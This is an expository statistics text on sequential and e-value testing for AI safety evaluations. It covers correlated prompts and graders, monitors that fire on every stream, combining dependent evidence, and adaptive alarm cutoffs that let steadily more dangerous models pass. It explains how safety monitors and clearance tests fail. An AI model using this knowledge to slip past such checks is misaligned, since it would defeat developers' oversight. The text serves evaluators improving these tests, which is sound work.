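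Public leaderboards also compare models repeatedly. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of ever reporting a false advantage for any model over another, however often the benchmark is rerun. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 9 of 20 single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs. The method would suit a developer who repeatedly tests a fixed list of release candidates. It doesn't by itself cover successive releases, because each new model adds comparisons that the original familywise error limit didn't include.

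## How correlated results break the guarantee

In the 20-prompt example, the developer placed one bet per prompt. Suppose good prompts are scarce, so she collects ten answers to each prompt from each model and has the grader compare them in ten pairs. The models are so consistent that all ten comparisons for a prompt come out the same way. The new model is no more harmful than the old one, and it gives the worse answers on exactly half the prompts.

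If she treats each comparison as a separate bet and stakes half her wealth every time ($\lambda = 0.5$), ten successes bring her wealth to $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. The first prompt alone produces ten successes half the time, and she passes the cutoff of 20 at the eighth answer. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% therefore gives a false alarm at least 50% of the time.

Only the first of the ten bets is fair. Once she has seen the first comparison, the chance of another success is either 1 or 0. After a success, her next bet is certain to multiply her wealth by 1.5. Ville's inequality covers only bets that are fair or unfavourable given everything that has happened so far.

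It doesn't help that the average is correct. Each comparison, taken alone, has a 50% chance of success, so each multiplier has an expected value of 1. But wealth is a product of multipliers, and its expected value also depends on how they vary together. If two fair outcomes $g_1$ and $g_2$, each +1 or −1, have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(1+\lambda g_1)(1+\lambda g_2)] = 1 + \lambda^2\rho.$$

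With perfect correlation and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 1.25 after two answers. After ten, her expected wealth is about 29.

Two identical answers per prompt are enough to push the false alarm rate above the bound. With ten prompts and two answers to each, the bettor places 20 bets, as in the original example, but her false alarm rate is 11% instead of 2.1%.

In a clearance test, treating correlated results as independent can lead developers to release unsafe models. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. The fixed plan for a 1% limit requires 299 trials without a failure. If the developer collects 300 answers from 30 prompts, the model passes whenever none of those 30 prompts is among the 1% it fails on, which has a probability of $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$.

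Real models are close to perfectly consistent on many harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and sampling temperature. Depending on the model, 72–82% of the prompts got the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) all 20 times. Qwen3-8B refused 92.5% of the time overall. If its answers had been independent, it would have refused all 20 times on at most 21% of the prompts, but its labels were unanimous on 72%.

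Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is too few, because a single answer can misrepresent how the model usually treats that prompt. Repeated answers measure that prompt more precisely, but they don't show how the model treats other prompts.

### The evidence unit

The developer therefore has to decide what counts as one observation, or evidence unit. It could be a single answer, a prompt with all its repeats, or a whole family of related tasks.

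Survey statisticians measure the cost of correlated observations with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If $n$ observations in a group have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is

$$1 + \rho(n-1)$$

times what it would be if they were independent. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.2 carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.95 they carry as much as 1.05. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that make this adjustment from the data, and describes them as a "sliding scale" between fully independent answers and one observation per group.

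That adjustment widens a confidence interval, but it doesn't make an unfair bet fair. Guo ran a betting test on useless candidates in 20,000 simulated trials per setting. At a within-cluster correlation of 0.95, the evidence crossed the acceptance threshold in 72.8% of trials when Guo counted each row of data as a new observation, and in 1.27% when Guo averaged each cluster into one observation. The correlation is extreme and the data are artificial, so 72.8% is not an estimate for any real evaluation. But the experiment confirms that the choice of observation unit alone can determine whether the bound holds.

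The right unit depends on how the developer samples. Suppose her pool contains many families of similar prompts. If she draws each prompt at random from the whole pool, the draws are independent, even when two come from the same family. If she first draws a family and then takes ten prompts from it, the family is the unit. Each dialogue or agent task is also a natural unit, because its steps depend on earlier ones. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of automated graders, treats the task as the unit and never counts repeated calls, or the same pair of answers in reverse order, as independent.

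Monitoring a deployed model is harder, because nobody draws the prompts at random. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists several links between live requests: they can share a user, an incident, a cache or a route through the provider's servers, and earlier answers influence later questions. It argues that a developer must justify assuming independence and can't obtain independence by collecting more tests.

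### A monitor that fired on every real stream

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured how an anytime-valid alarm behaves when its assumption fails. Their system corrects a fixed model's forecasts with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that revises a running estimate after each observation. A monitor tracks the size of the filter's errors, and when the monitor raises an alarm, the filter adapts faster.

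The monitor ranks each new error score among up to 250 recent ones and bets that the ranks are not evenly spread. The bet is fair if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent scores from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but scores that drift or come in runs are not. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches the usual threshold of 20, and the wealth then resets.

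On artificial exchangeable scores, the monitor raised an alarm in only 1 of 60 runs when it started without past scores, as it did in the real system, and in none of 60 when it started with a full set. Han and Qu then ran it on five real series: two of electricity-transformer measurements, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. They combined these with three forecasting models, three random seeds and three versions of the system, for 135 runs. Under a valid 5% bound, at most about seven of these runs would have an alarm on average. All 135 had alarms, ranging from 18 to 1,340 per run.

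The 135 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they all come from five recordings. The real data may also have drifted, in which case an alarm would be correct to reject exchangeability. Han and Qu therefore ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, only a smooth pattern plus independent noise. It raised alarms in all 60 runs, 33 to 42 times in each. The system's scores can thus violate exchangeability even when the data don't drift, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the system is responsible.

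The alarms made the filter much less accurate on the weather series. During a burst of large errors, the monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the filter in its fast-adapting state. At the step with the largest error, the monitored filter did 12 times worse than the same filter without a monitor. Over the whole run, its average squared error was 2.6 to 3.1, compared with 0.36 without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the errors grew past the study's safety limit in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this failure to one part of the alarm response, a reset of the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. When the true values arrived 96 steps late, as they might in practice, no run failed in this way, but the monitored filter was still less accurate.

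Replacing the test did not help. Han and Qu replayed the same data through e-detectors, which continually restart the bet, and the e-detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a cutoff of 100,000. A simple rule that limits the influence of any single outlying error did help, and it needs no statistical guarantee.

In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) assumes that dependence over time is typically weak enough for tests of weather forecasts and robot positions to remain valid. That may be true of those systems, but Han and Qu's counts are a good reason to measure the dependence each time.

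None of this gives a false alarm rate for safety evaluations. Consecutive weather readings resemble each other far more than prompts drawn at random from a pool. The null hypothesis also differs, because an alarm test with a 1% limit allows drift below that limit and so doesn't require exchangeability. A monitor that tests only whether a model's behaviour has changed is closer to Han and Qu's test.

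The result shows that even with correct code and a valid theorem, the guarantee can fail if the data violate the theorem's condition. It also suggests a danger for any developer who retrains a model after each alarm and feeds the new results to the same monitor, since retraining may make those results depend on earlier ones.

### Evaluations with shared prompts, graders or parents

Correlation between evaluations can make errors occur together. If twenty tests, each with a 5% false rejection rate, always agree, the chance of at least one false rejection is only 5%, compared with 64% for independent tests, but any false rejection then occurs in all twenty. When the tests are used to clear models for release, a single failure that releases twenty unsafe models may be worse than scattered errors that the developer can discover one at a time.

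Models with a common parent are likely to share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they share a developer or base architecture, or are similar in size. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. The comparison covers knowledge questions and similar tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous behaviour in successive checkpoints.

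Deriving models from the same parent affects the validity of the tests only if the models are also tested on the same prompts. Once a model is fixed, so is its failure rate, and a fresh random sample of prompts tests that rate regardless of how related models performed. If the developer reuses the prompts, the first model's results help predict the second's, and bets that were fair separately may not be fair in sequence.

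A shared grader can cause two problems. If the grader always overlooks one kind of harmful answer, every evaluation has the same bias, which fresh prompts can't remove. If the grader varies, for example because its provider updates it halfway through, results from the same period rise and fall together.

Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten automated judges from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so by the design effect the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

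Hossain and colleagues also compared two ways of counting votes on samples of 100 pairs of answers. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples from one category of questions, while a test with one observation per pair found one in 52%. The reference labels favoured one side, so the extra findings were not necessarily false, but the votes didn't support that much certainty.

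### Combining dependent e-values

A developer may want to combine the e-values from several evaluations. Multiplying them is like betting the winnings from one evaluation on the next, but the product may not be a valid e-value if the evaluations are dependent. Suppose an e-value equals 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, so it is valid. If a second evaluation repeats the first, the product equals 400 with probability 0.05, and its mean is 20, which exceeds the limit of 1 for a valid e-value.

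The average of the two scores still has a mean of 1, however the scores depend on each other, because the mean of an average is the average of the means. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that no valid rule that treats all the evaluations alike can give a larger value than the average when the average is above 1. Suppose such a rule turned some set of scores with average $a > 1$ into a larger value $b$. Let the evaluations receive those scores in random order with probability $1/a$, and all receive zero otherwise. Each score would then have a mean of 1, but the rule's output would have a mean of at least $b/a > 1$, so the rule would not be valid.

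Averaging is safe but loses a lot of power when the evidence is independent. Two e-values of 10 have a product of 100 but an average of 10. If one evaluation out of twenty produces strong evidence and the others end near zero, that one must reach about 400, the same cutoff as under Bonferroni's correction, to bring the average to 20.

Vovk and Wang explain that the product works without full independence if each e-value has a mean of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Fresh random prompts for each model would ensure this. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) warns that the product varies widely even then. If the e-values are independent, one can instead average the products of all pairs. With e-values of 10, 10 and 0.1, the full product is 10, the plain average is 6.7 and the average over pairs is 34.

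The minimum is also valid under any dependence. A large minimum is evidence that every null hypothesis is false, whereas a large product or average is evidence only that at least one is false.

| Rule | Dependence allowed | What a high score supports in alarm tests | What a high score supports in clearance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Each e-value valid given the earlier ones | At least one model is unsafe | At least one model is safe |
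| Average | Any | At least one model is unsafe | At least one model is safe |
| Minimum | Any | Every model is unsafe | Every model is safe |

The average is therefore usually the right choice for alarms when evaluations are dependent. When a model must pass several evaluations before release, the developer needs the minimum, because showing that the model is safe in at least one respect is not enough. The minimum rises only as fast as the slowest evaluation.

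These rules apply to finished evaluations. If several evaluations run at once and the developer uses the results of some to decide when to stop another, each bet must be fair given all the results she has seen, not only those from its own evaluation. Guo's validity condition refers to this joint history for the same reason.

### Error guarantees that survive dependence

When the developer needs a separate decision on each model, several of the rules for a whole series tolerate any dependence between the tests.

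| Rule | What it limits | Dependence allowed between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, alpha-spending | Familywise error rate | Any |
| e-Holm | Familywise error rate, for a fixed set | Any |
| e-BH | False discovery rate, for a fixed set | Any |
| e-LOND | False discovery rate, for an open series | Any |
| r-LOND | False discovery rate, for an open series | Any, with stricter cutoffs |
| LOND | False discovery rate, for an open series | Independence or a form of positive dependence |
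| e-LORD, e-SAFFRON | False discovery rate, for an open series | Each e-value valid given all earlier results |

The e-Holm rule, which Gao and colleagues use for their leaderboards, is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni's correction. It starts with a cutoff of 20 and adds the difference between 20 and each e-value below 20. If five of ten models have e-values of 1 and the other five have e-values above 20, the cutoff is 20 + (5 × 19) = 115, compared with 200 under Bonferroni.

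*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, which applies to sets of evaluations that finish together. With twenty evaluations and a 5% false discovery rate, it raises alarms for the $k$ largest e-values if they are all at least $400/k$. Five alarms, for example, require five e-values of at least 80.

For an open series, the older LOND rule uses p-values and needs them to be independent or positively dependent. Its robust version, r-LOND, allows any dependence but must divide the error rate of the twentieth test by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{20} \approx 3.6$. *Online multiple testing with e-values* shows that e-LOND allows any dependence without this division. The paper gives reused data and experiments that overlap in time as main reasons for wanting such robustness.

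All of these rules assume that each test is valid. They can't correct the error of the bettor who counted ten identical answers as ten bets, because her first evaluation already has a false alarm rate of at least 50%. A developer who uses e-LOND because her evaluations are correlated must still choose the right unit within each one.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most reliable repair is to treat each prompt, rather than each answer, as one unit of evidence. The developer averages the ten outcomes for a prompt and places one bet on the average. In the clearance test with the largest bet, a clean run still takes 299 prompts, which now means 2,990 answers. But a harmful answer does less damage. If one of the ten answers is harmful, she loses 9% of her wealth on that prompt, whereas with one answer per prompt, a single harmful answer would lose her everything.

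Very large units make tests slow. Gao and colleagues divide a benchmark into blocks that they can justify treating as independent, such as separate dialogues. They recommend treating each complete run of the benchmark as one observation if a shared cache, a provider's internal state or a grader's randomness could make the blocks dependent. On ACEBench, a test of how well models use software tools, their block method identified the four best models after 4 complete runs, while the version with one observation per run had not identified them after 20. In their simulations, a method that bet on individual items exceeded its error limit when items within a dialogue were dependent.

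They also require the developer to fix the blocks in advance, because choosing the division that gives the most findings would be another way to select on the results. They point out that neither a table of scores nor different random seeds can prove independence.

With few units, the usual statistical adjustment is unreliable too. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need at least about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8–12%. A betting test has no such minimum, though it may need many units to reach a decision.

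Fresh prompts remove the dependence that comes from reuse, but evaluators must write or buy new ones for every model. A large private pool costs less over time, and random draws from it support claims about the pool. But if an expert writes each new batch by varying a few templates, the template may be the real unit of observation, and a thousand new prompts could amount to a few dozen observations.

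A developer who can't use larger units or fresh prompts can model the dependence between results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives each group of questions its own random shift, which raises or lowers all scores in the group. This assumes the same correlation within every group. One way to check that assumption is to compare the result, on held-out data, with an estimate that doesn't rely on it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate.

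In a betting test, the model of dependence must limit the probability of the next success given the earlier outcomes. Suppose the developer assumes that after one success on a prompt, a safe model's chance of another is at most 90%. A fair ticket on a further success can then pay at most $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, so nine more successes multiply her wealth by at most 2.6, compared with 38 for the naive bettor. But if the true chance is 100%, even these tickets are favourable, and the 5% bound fails again. Modelling the dependence saves data, but the guarantee then depends on a number that the developer has to estimate.

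Finally, she can check the whole procedure on data where she knows the answer. For an alarm test, she can compare a model with itself. Gao and colleagues split 20 runs of the same model into two groups of ten and treated them as two models, so any reported advantage was false. The item-level method reported more false advantages than their own method did. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* applies the idea to graders by showing them two identical answers and counting how often they prefer one. For a clearance test, she needs a model she knows is unsafe, ideally one with a failure rate just over the limit.

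Such checks require a lot of testing, because each run must be as long as a real evaluation. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 independent runs without an alarm ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$). The developer must also reproduce the conditions of real use, including any retraining that follows an alarm. Han and Qu's monitor passed when they gave it independent scores and failed in all 60 runs when the scores came from the complete system.

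## Cutoffs that move to hold a target alarm rate

The betting tests limit the chance of a wrong decision, but correlated results can invalidate that limit. Adaptive conformal inference has no null hypothesis and instead keeps the share of evaluations that end in an alarm close to a target the developer chooses. Because this guarantee doesn't concern the chance of a wrong decision, it holds however the results are correlated.

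The method comes from conformal prediction, a forecasting technique that puts an interval around each forecast, wide enough that the true value should fall outside it only, say, 5% of the time. The forecaster records how far off each past forecast was and sets the width near the 95th percentile of those errors. An alarm rule can work the same way. Suppose a developer has danger scores for 19 earlier models and raises an alarm when a new model scores higher than all of them. If the 20 scores are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of an alarm is 5%. But if every model is more capable than the last and so scores higher, this rule raises an alarm every time.

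Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the percentile that sets a prediction interval after each forecast. This keeps the miss rate, the share of outcomes that fall outside the interval, near its target even when the data drift. They tested the method on market and election data, so applying it to safety evaluations is an extrapolation. An alarm would correspond to a miss, and the cutoff to the interval's width.

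### The update and its bound

Suppose each evaluation gives a danger score between 0 and 1, and the developer raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cutoff $q_t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 for an alarm and 0 for a pass, and let $\alpha$ now stand for the target alarm rate instead of an error probability. In the version that Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse, the next cutoff is

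$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, an alarm raises the cutoff by 0.0475 and a pass lowers it by 0.0025, so one alarm offsets 19 passes.

The cutoff can't wander far. Once it is above 1, no score can exceed it, so the next evaluation is a pass and the cutoff falls. Once it is below 0, every score exceeds it, so the next evaluation is an alarm and the cutoff rises. If it starts between 0 and 1, it therefore stays between $-\eta\alpha$ and $1+\eta(1-\alpha)$, a range of width $1+\eta$. Let $A_T$ be the number of alarms in $T$ evaluations. Adding up all the steps gives

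$$q_{T+1} - q_1 = \eta\,(A_T - \alpha T).$$

The left side is at most $1+\eta$ in size, so

$$\left|\frac{A_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

The proof uses no probabilities, so the scores may be correlated, drift over time or come from an opponent who knows the cutoff, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

With the numbers above, the bound is $21/T$. The original version, which moves the percentile instead of the cutoff, gives $20/T$ by the same argument if it starts at 5%. After 20 evaluations, the $20/T$ bound is 1.0, which is no constraint because two rates can never differ by more than 1. After 1,000 evaluations, which would take a developer about 38 years at 26 a year, the bound is 0.02, so the alarm rate must lie between 3% and 7%.

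A larger step tightens the bound but makes the cutoff jump around more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of only 0.005 and a target miss rate of 10% to forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and the vote totals of about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election. With a fixed percentile, the miss rate rose well above the target for Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, and on election night whenever the counting reached a new time zone. With the moving percentile, it stayed as close to 10% as it would if each forecast had an independent 10% chance of missing. This is much better than the theorem guarantees, since the bound at that step size is still 6 percentage points after 3,000 counties.

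The choice of score mattered too. When Gibbs and Candès measured the stock errors without dividing by the predicted volatility, the miss rate over two-year windows swung widely around the target, although the long-run bound still held. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this long-run guarantee weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream.

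### Letting a bettor set the cutoff

Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, remove the step size by using the Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy. The bettor wagers on alarms, and her stake is the cutoff. With a 5% target, she wins 0.95 times her stake after an alarm and loses 0.05 times her stake after a pass. If her wealth after $t$ evaluations is $W_t$, the next cutoff is

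$$q_{t+1} = \frac{A_t - \alpha t}{t+1}\, W_t.$$

The numerator is the number of alarms minus the target number. When there are too many alarms, the fraction and her wealth both grow, so the cutoff climbs quickly. When there are too few, the cutoff turns negative and forces an alarm. Her wealth is used here only to choose the cutoff and is not evidence against any model's safety.

Suppose every model has the highest possible score, 1. The cutoff starts at 0 and moves to 0.475, 0.92 and 1.66, so the first three models raise alarms and the fourth passes. Six of the first 20 evaluations raise alarms, a rate of 30%.

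Podkopaev and colleagues prove that the alarm rate approaches the target in the long run if the scores are bounded, but they don't show how fast. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, supply a rate. An alarm can happen only while the cutoff is below the score, and so below 1. The bettor can therefore win at most 0.95 per evaluation, and her wealth never exceeds $1 + 0.95T$. But the strategy's potential function guarantees her at least $e^{E^2/(2T)}/\sqrt{24T}$, where $E = A_T - \alpha T$. If $E$ were too large, the guaranteed sum would exceed the most she could have won. Solving for $E$ gives

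$$\left|\frac{A_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\big(\sqrt{24T}\,(1+0.95T)\big)}{T}}.$$

| Evaluations | Largest gap from a 5% target, fixed step of 0.05 | Largest gap from a 5% target, betting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The experiments by Podkopaev and colleagues also show the betting method missing more often than its 10% target. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and two abrupt changes, it missed about 12%. On electricity demand it missed 10.9%, compared with 10.1% for a fixed step and 9.9% for a shrinking one. On the prices of five stocks over five years, it missed 15.2%, compared with 14.0% for the fixed step, 20.4% for the shrinking step and 30.6% for the forecasting software's own intervals.

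The researchers acknowledge that their method can fall short of the target in finite samples, but they consider the difference usually small and of little practical interest. That is fair for the electricity data, but for the stocks, the method adjusted each cutoff once a week, fewer than 240 times in all, and missed about 1.5 times as often as intended. Most evaluation streams would be even shorter. The method does spare the developer from tuning step sizes, which is useful because badly chosen steps in the same experiments made the intervals far too wide or slow to recover after a change.

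Part of the trouble may be that the Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy suits outcomes of similar size, while at a 5% target a win is 19 times as large as a loss. Liu and colleagues instead use a bettor who divides her wealth between two tickets. One multiplies its share by 20 after an alarm, the other multiplies its share by about 1.05 after a pass, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both are fair bets if the chance of an alarm is 5%. She averages over all fixed ways of dividing her money, which is again the method of mixtures. In their experiments, this gave a better trade-off between interval width and miss rate than the earlier methods.

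### Alarms on a schedule

A method can guarantee its alarm rate even if its alarms carry no information about the models. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, treat forecasting as a repeated game with two payoffs, the miss rate and the length of the intervals. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability gives conditions under which a player can steer her average payoffs into a target set whatever her opponent does. Principato and Stoltz note that if only the miss rate matters, the forecaster can always control it by alternating between the widest interval and an empty one in the right proportion. A developer could do the same by raising an alarm on every 20th model and passing the other 19, without looking at any scores. Her alarm rate after 20 evaluations would be exactly 5%, a better result than either column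 of the table shows.

This is why Principato and Stoltz also ask for short intervals. For alarms, this means keeping the average cutoff low while the alarm rate stays at or below the target. Their strategy forecasts the opponent's next move and picks the narrowest interval that would meet the target if the forecast were right. In the long run, it keeps the miss rate at or below the target on any sequence. If the data are exchangeable, its intervals are also essentially as short as those of ordinary conformal prediction. Principato and Stoltz know of no earlier strategy that achieves both. Against an adversary, however, the guaranteed length is the longest interval possible, which corresponds to a cutoff that no score can exceed. The results also hold only in the long run, so they give a developer no figure for her first 20 models.

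### What a tight alarm rate costs

Suppose the scores are independent and some fixed cutoff would give each evaluation exactly a 5% chance of an alarm. The number of alarms at that cutoff would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0475\,T}$, which is about 7 in 1,000 evaluations and 22 in 10,000. The fixed-step rule always keeps the count within 21 of the target. After 10,000 evaluations, the count at the correct cutoff would be outside that limit about a third of the time, so the rule has to move away from the correct cutoff to keep the count within the limit.

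Gui and colleagues work out how much this must cost. They require the gap between actual and target rate to be at most $\kappa T^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means a tighter guarantee, and they count how often a method disagrees with one that knows the correct cutoff. The smallest number of disagreements that any method can promise grows as

$$T^{\max\{1/2,\ \beta\}}.$$

When $\beta$ is at most $1/2$, the guarantee doesn't change how fast disagreements with the correct cutoff grow, because learning the cutoff from data already causes about $\sqrt{T}$ of them. Above $1/2$, the guarantee is the main source of disagreements. The fixed-step rule has $\beta = 1$, so in the worst case it disagrees with the correct cutoff on a constant share of evaluations.

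They also give a method that achieves the best possible growth. It uses the ordinary percentile of past scores and departs from it only when the next outcome could break the limit. In simulations with 250,000 observations, repeated 500 times, this method differed from the correct cutoff less than did a moving cutoff with shrinking steps and the same guarantee.

A forecaster can accept an occasional overruled interval, but in a safety evaluation, overruling means ignoring the score. With a 5% target and an allowance of $0.5\sqrt{T}$ alarms on either side, the method can't raise an alarm on either of the first two models, whatever their scores. If it raises one on the third, it can't raise another before the tenth.

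### A target rate is not a danger level

In forecasting, forecasters observe the true value after each forecast, so a miss is a real error. In a safety evaluation, an alarm means only that a model's score passed the cutoff. The rule updates the cutoff without using whether the model was dangerous, so its guarantee can't cover how well alarms identify dangerous models. If the rule flags 5% of models, anywhere from none to all of those alarms may be correct.

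This example compares three rules on 50 successive models, assuming that a model scoring above 0.6 is actually dangerous. The moving cutoff starts at 0.5, with a step of 0.05 and a target alarm rate of 5%.

| Scores of the 50 models | Alarms, moving cutoff | Alarms, every 20th model | Alarms, fixed level of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rising by 0.01 each time, from 0.51 to 1 | 13 | 2 | 40 |
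| All 1 | 13 | 2 | 50 |

In the middle row, every model is more dangerous than the one before. The moving cutoff rises with their scores and eventually raises an alarm for one model in four. It passes 37 models, including the last, which has the highest possible score of 1. This resembles the slow decline in the medical-software simulations, where each update had to match only the latest approved version. If later models also score 1, the alarm rate falls to one in 20. The rule can also raise false alarms. If every model scores 0, the cutoff falls until the 202nd evaluation raises an alarm about a harmless model, as does every 20th evaluation after that.

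A developer could try to fix this by adjusting the cutoff in response to real errors, lowering it whenever a model that passed turned out to be dangerous and raising it slightly otherwise. The summing argument would then limit the share of evaluations in which a dangerous model passes. But she would have to learn whether each model was dangerous before the next evaluation, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. The limit is also loose, since the same settings would allow 11 of the first 20 models to be dangerous and still pass.

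A release decision therefore needs a fixed danger level, such as the 1% failure limit in the clearance tests. That level has to come from a judgement about harm, and the alarm rate then depends on how many models exceed it. If ten models in a row exceed the limit, the alarm rate for those ten should be 100%.

### Rationing human review

The moving cutoff is more useful when reviewers' time is scarce. Suppose an automated grader scores 2,000 routine conversations a day for signs of trouble, and reviewers can read about 100. Because the cutoff never leaves its range, the summing argument works for any stretch of the stream, not just from the beginning. The rule therefore selects between 79 and 121 conversations every day, even if the grader's provider updates it overnight and all the scores shift. A fixed cutoff might then send the reviewers nothing or all 2,000.

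Reviewing 100 conversations at random also fixes the workload and, unlike the moving cutoff, gives an unbiased estimate of how often conversations go wrong. A developer could have reviewers spend some of their time on a random sample and the rest on conversations flagged by the cutoff.

She can also keep a fixed danger level above the moving cutoff. Every result above that level goes to a reviewer and doesn't count toward the cutoff's update. The workload guarantee then covers only the remaining results, so the total can rightly exceed 121 cases on a day with many results above the danger level.

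The cutoff is worth recording because the alarm rate can look normal while scores climb. If scores rise by 0.001 per evaluation, the rule raises an alarm about 7% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 5% over a few hundred evaluations. But the cutoff rises by 0.1 every hundred evaluations.
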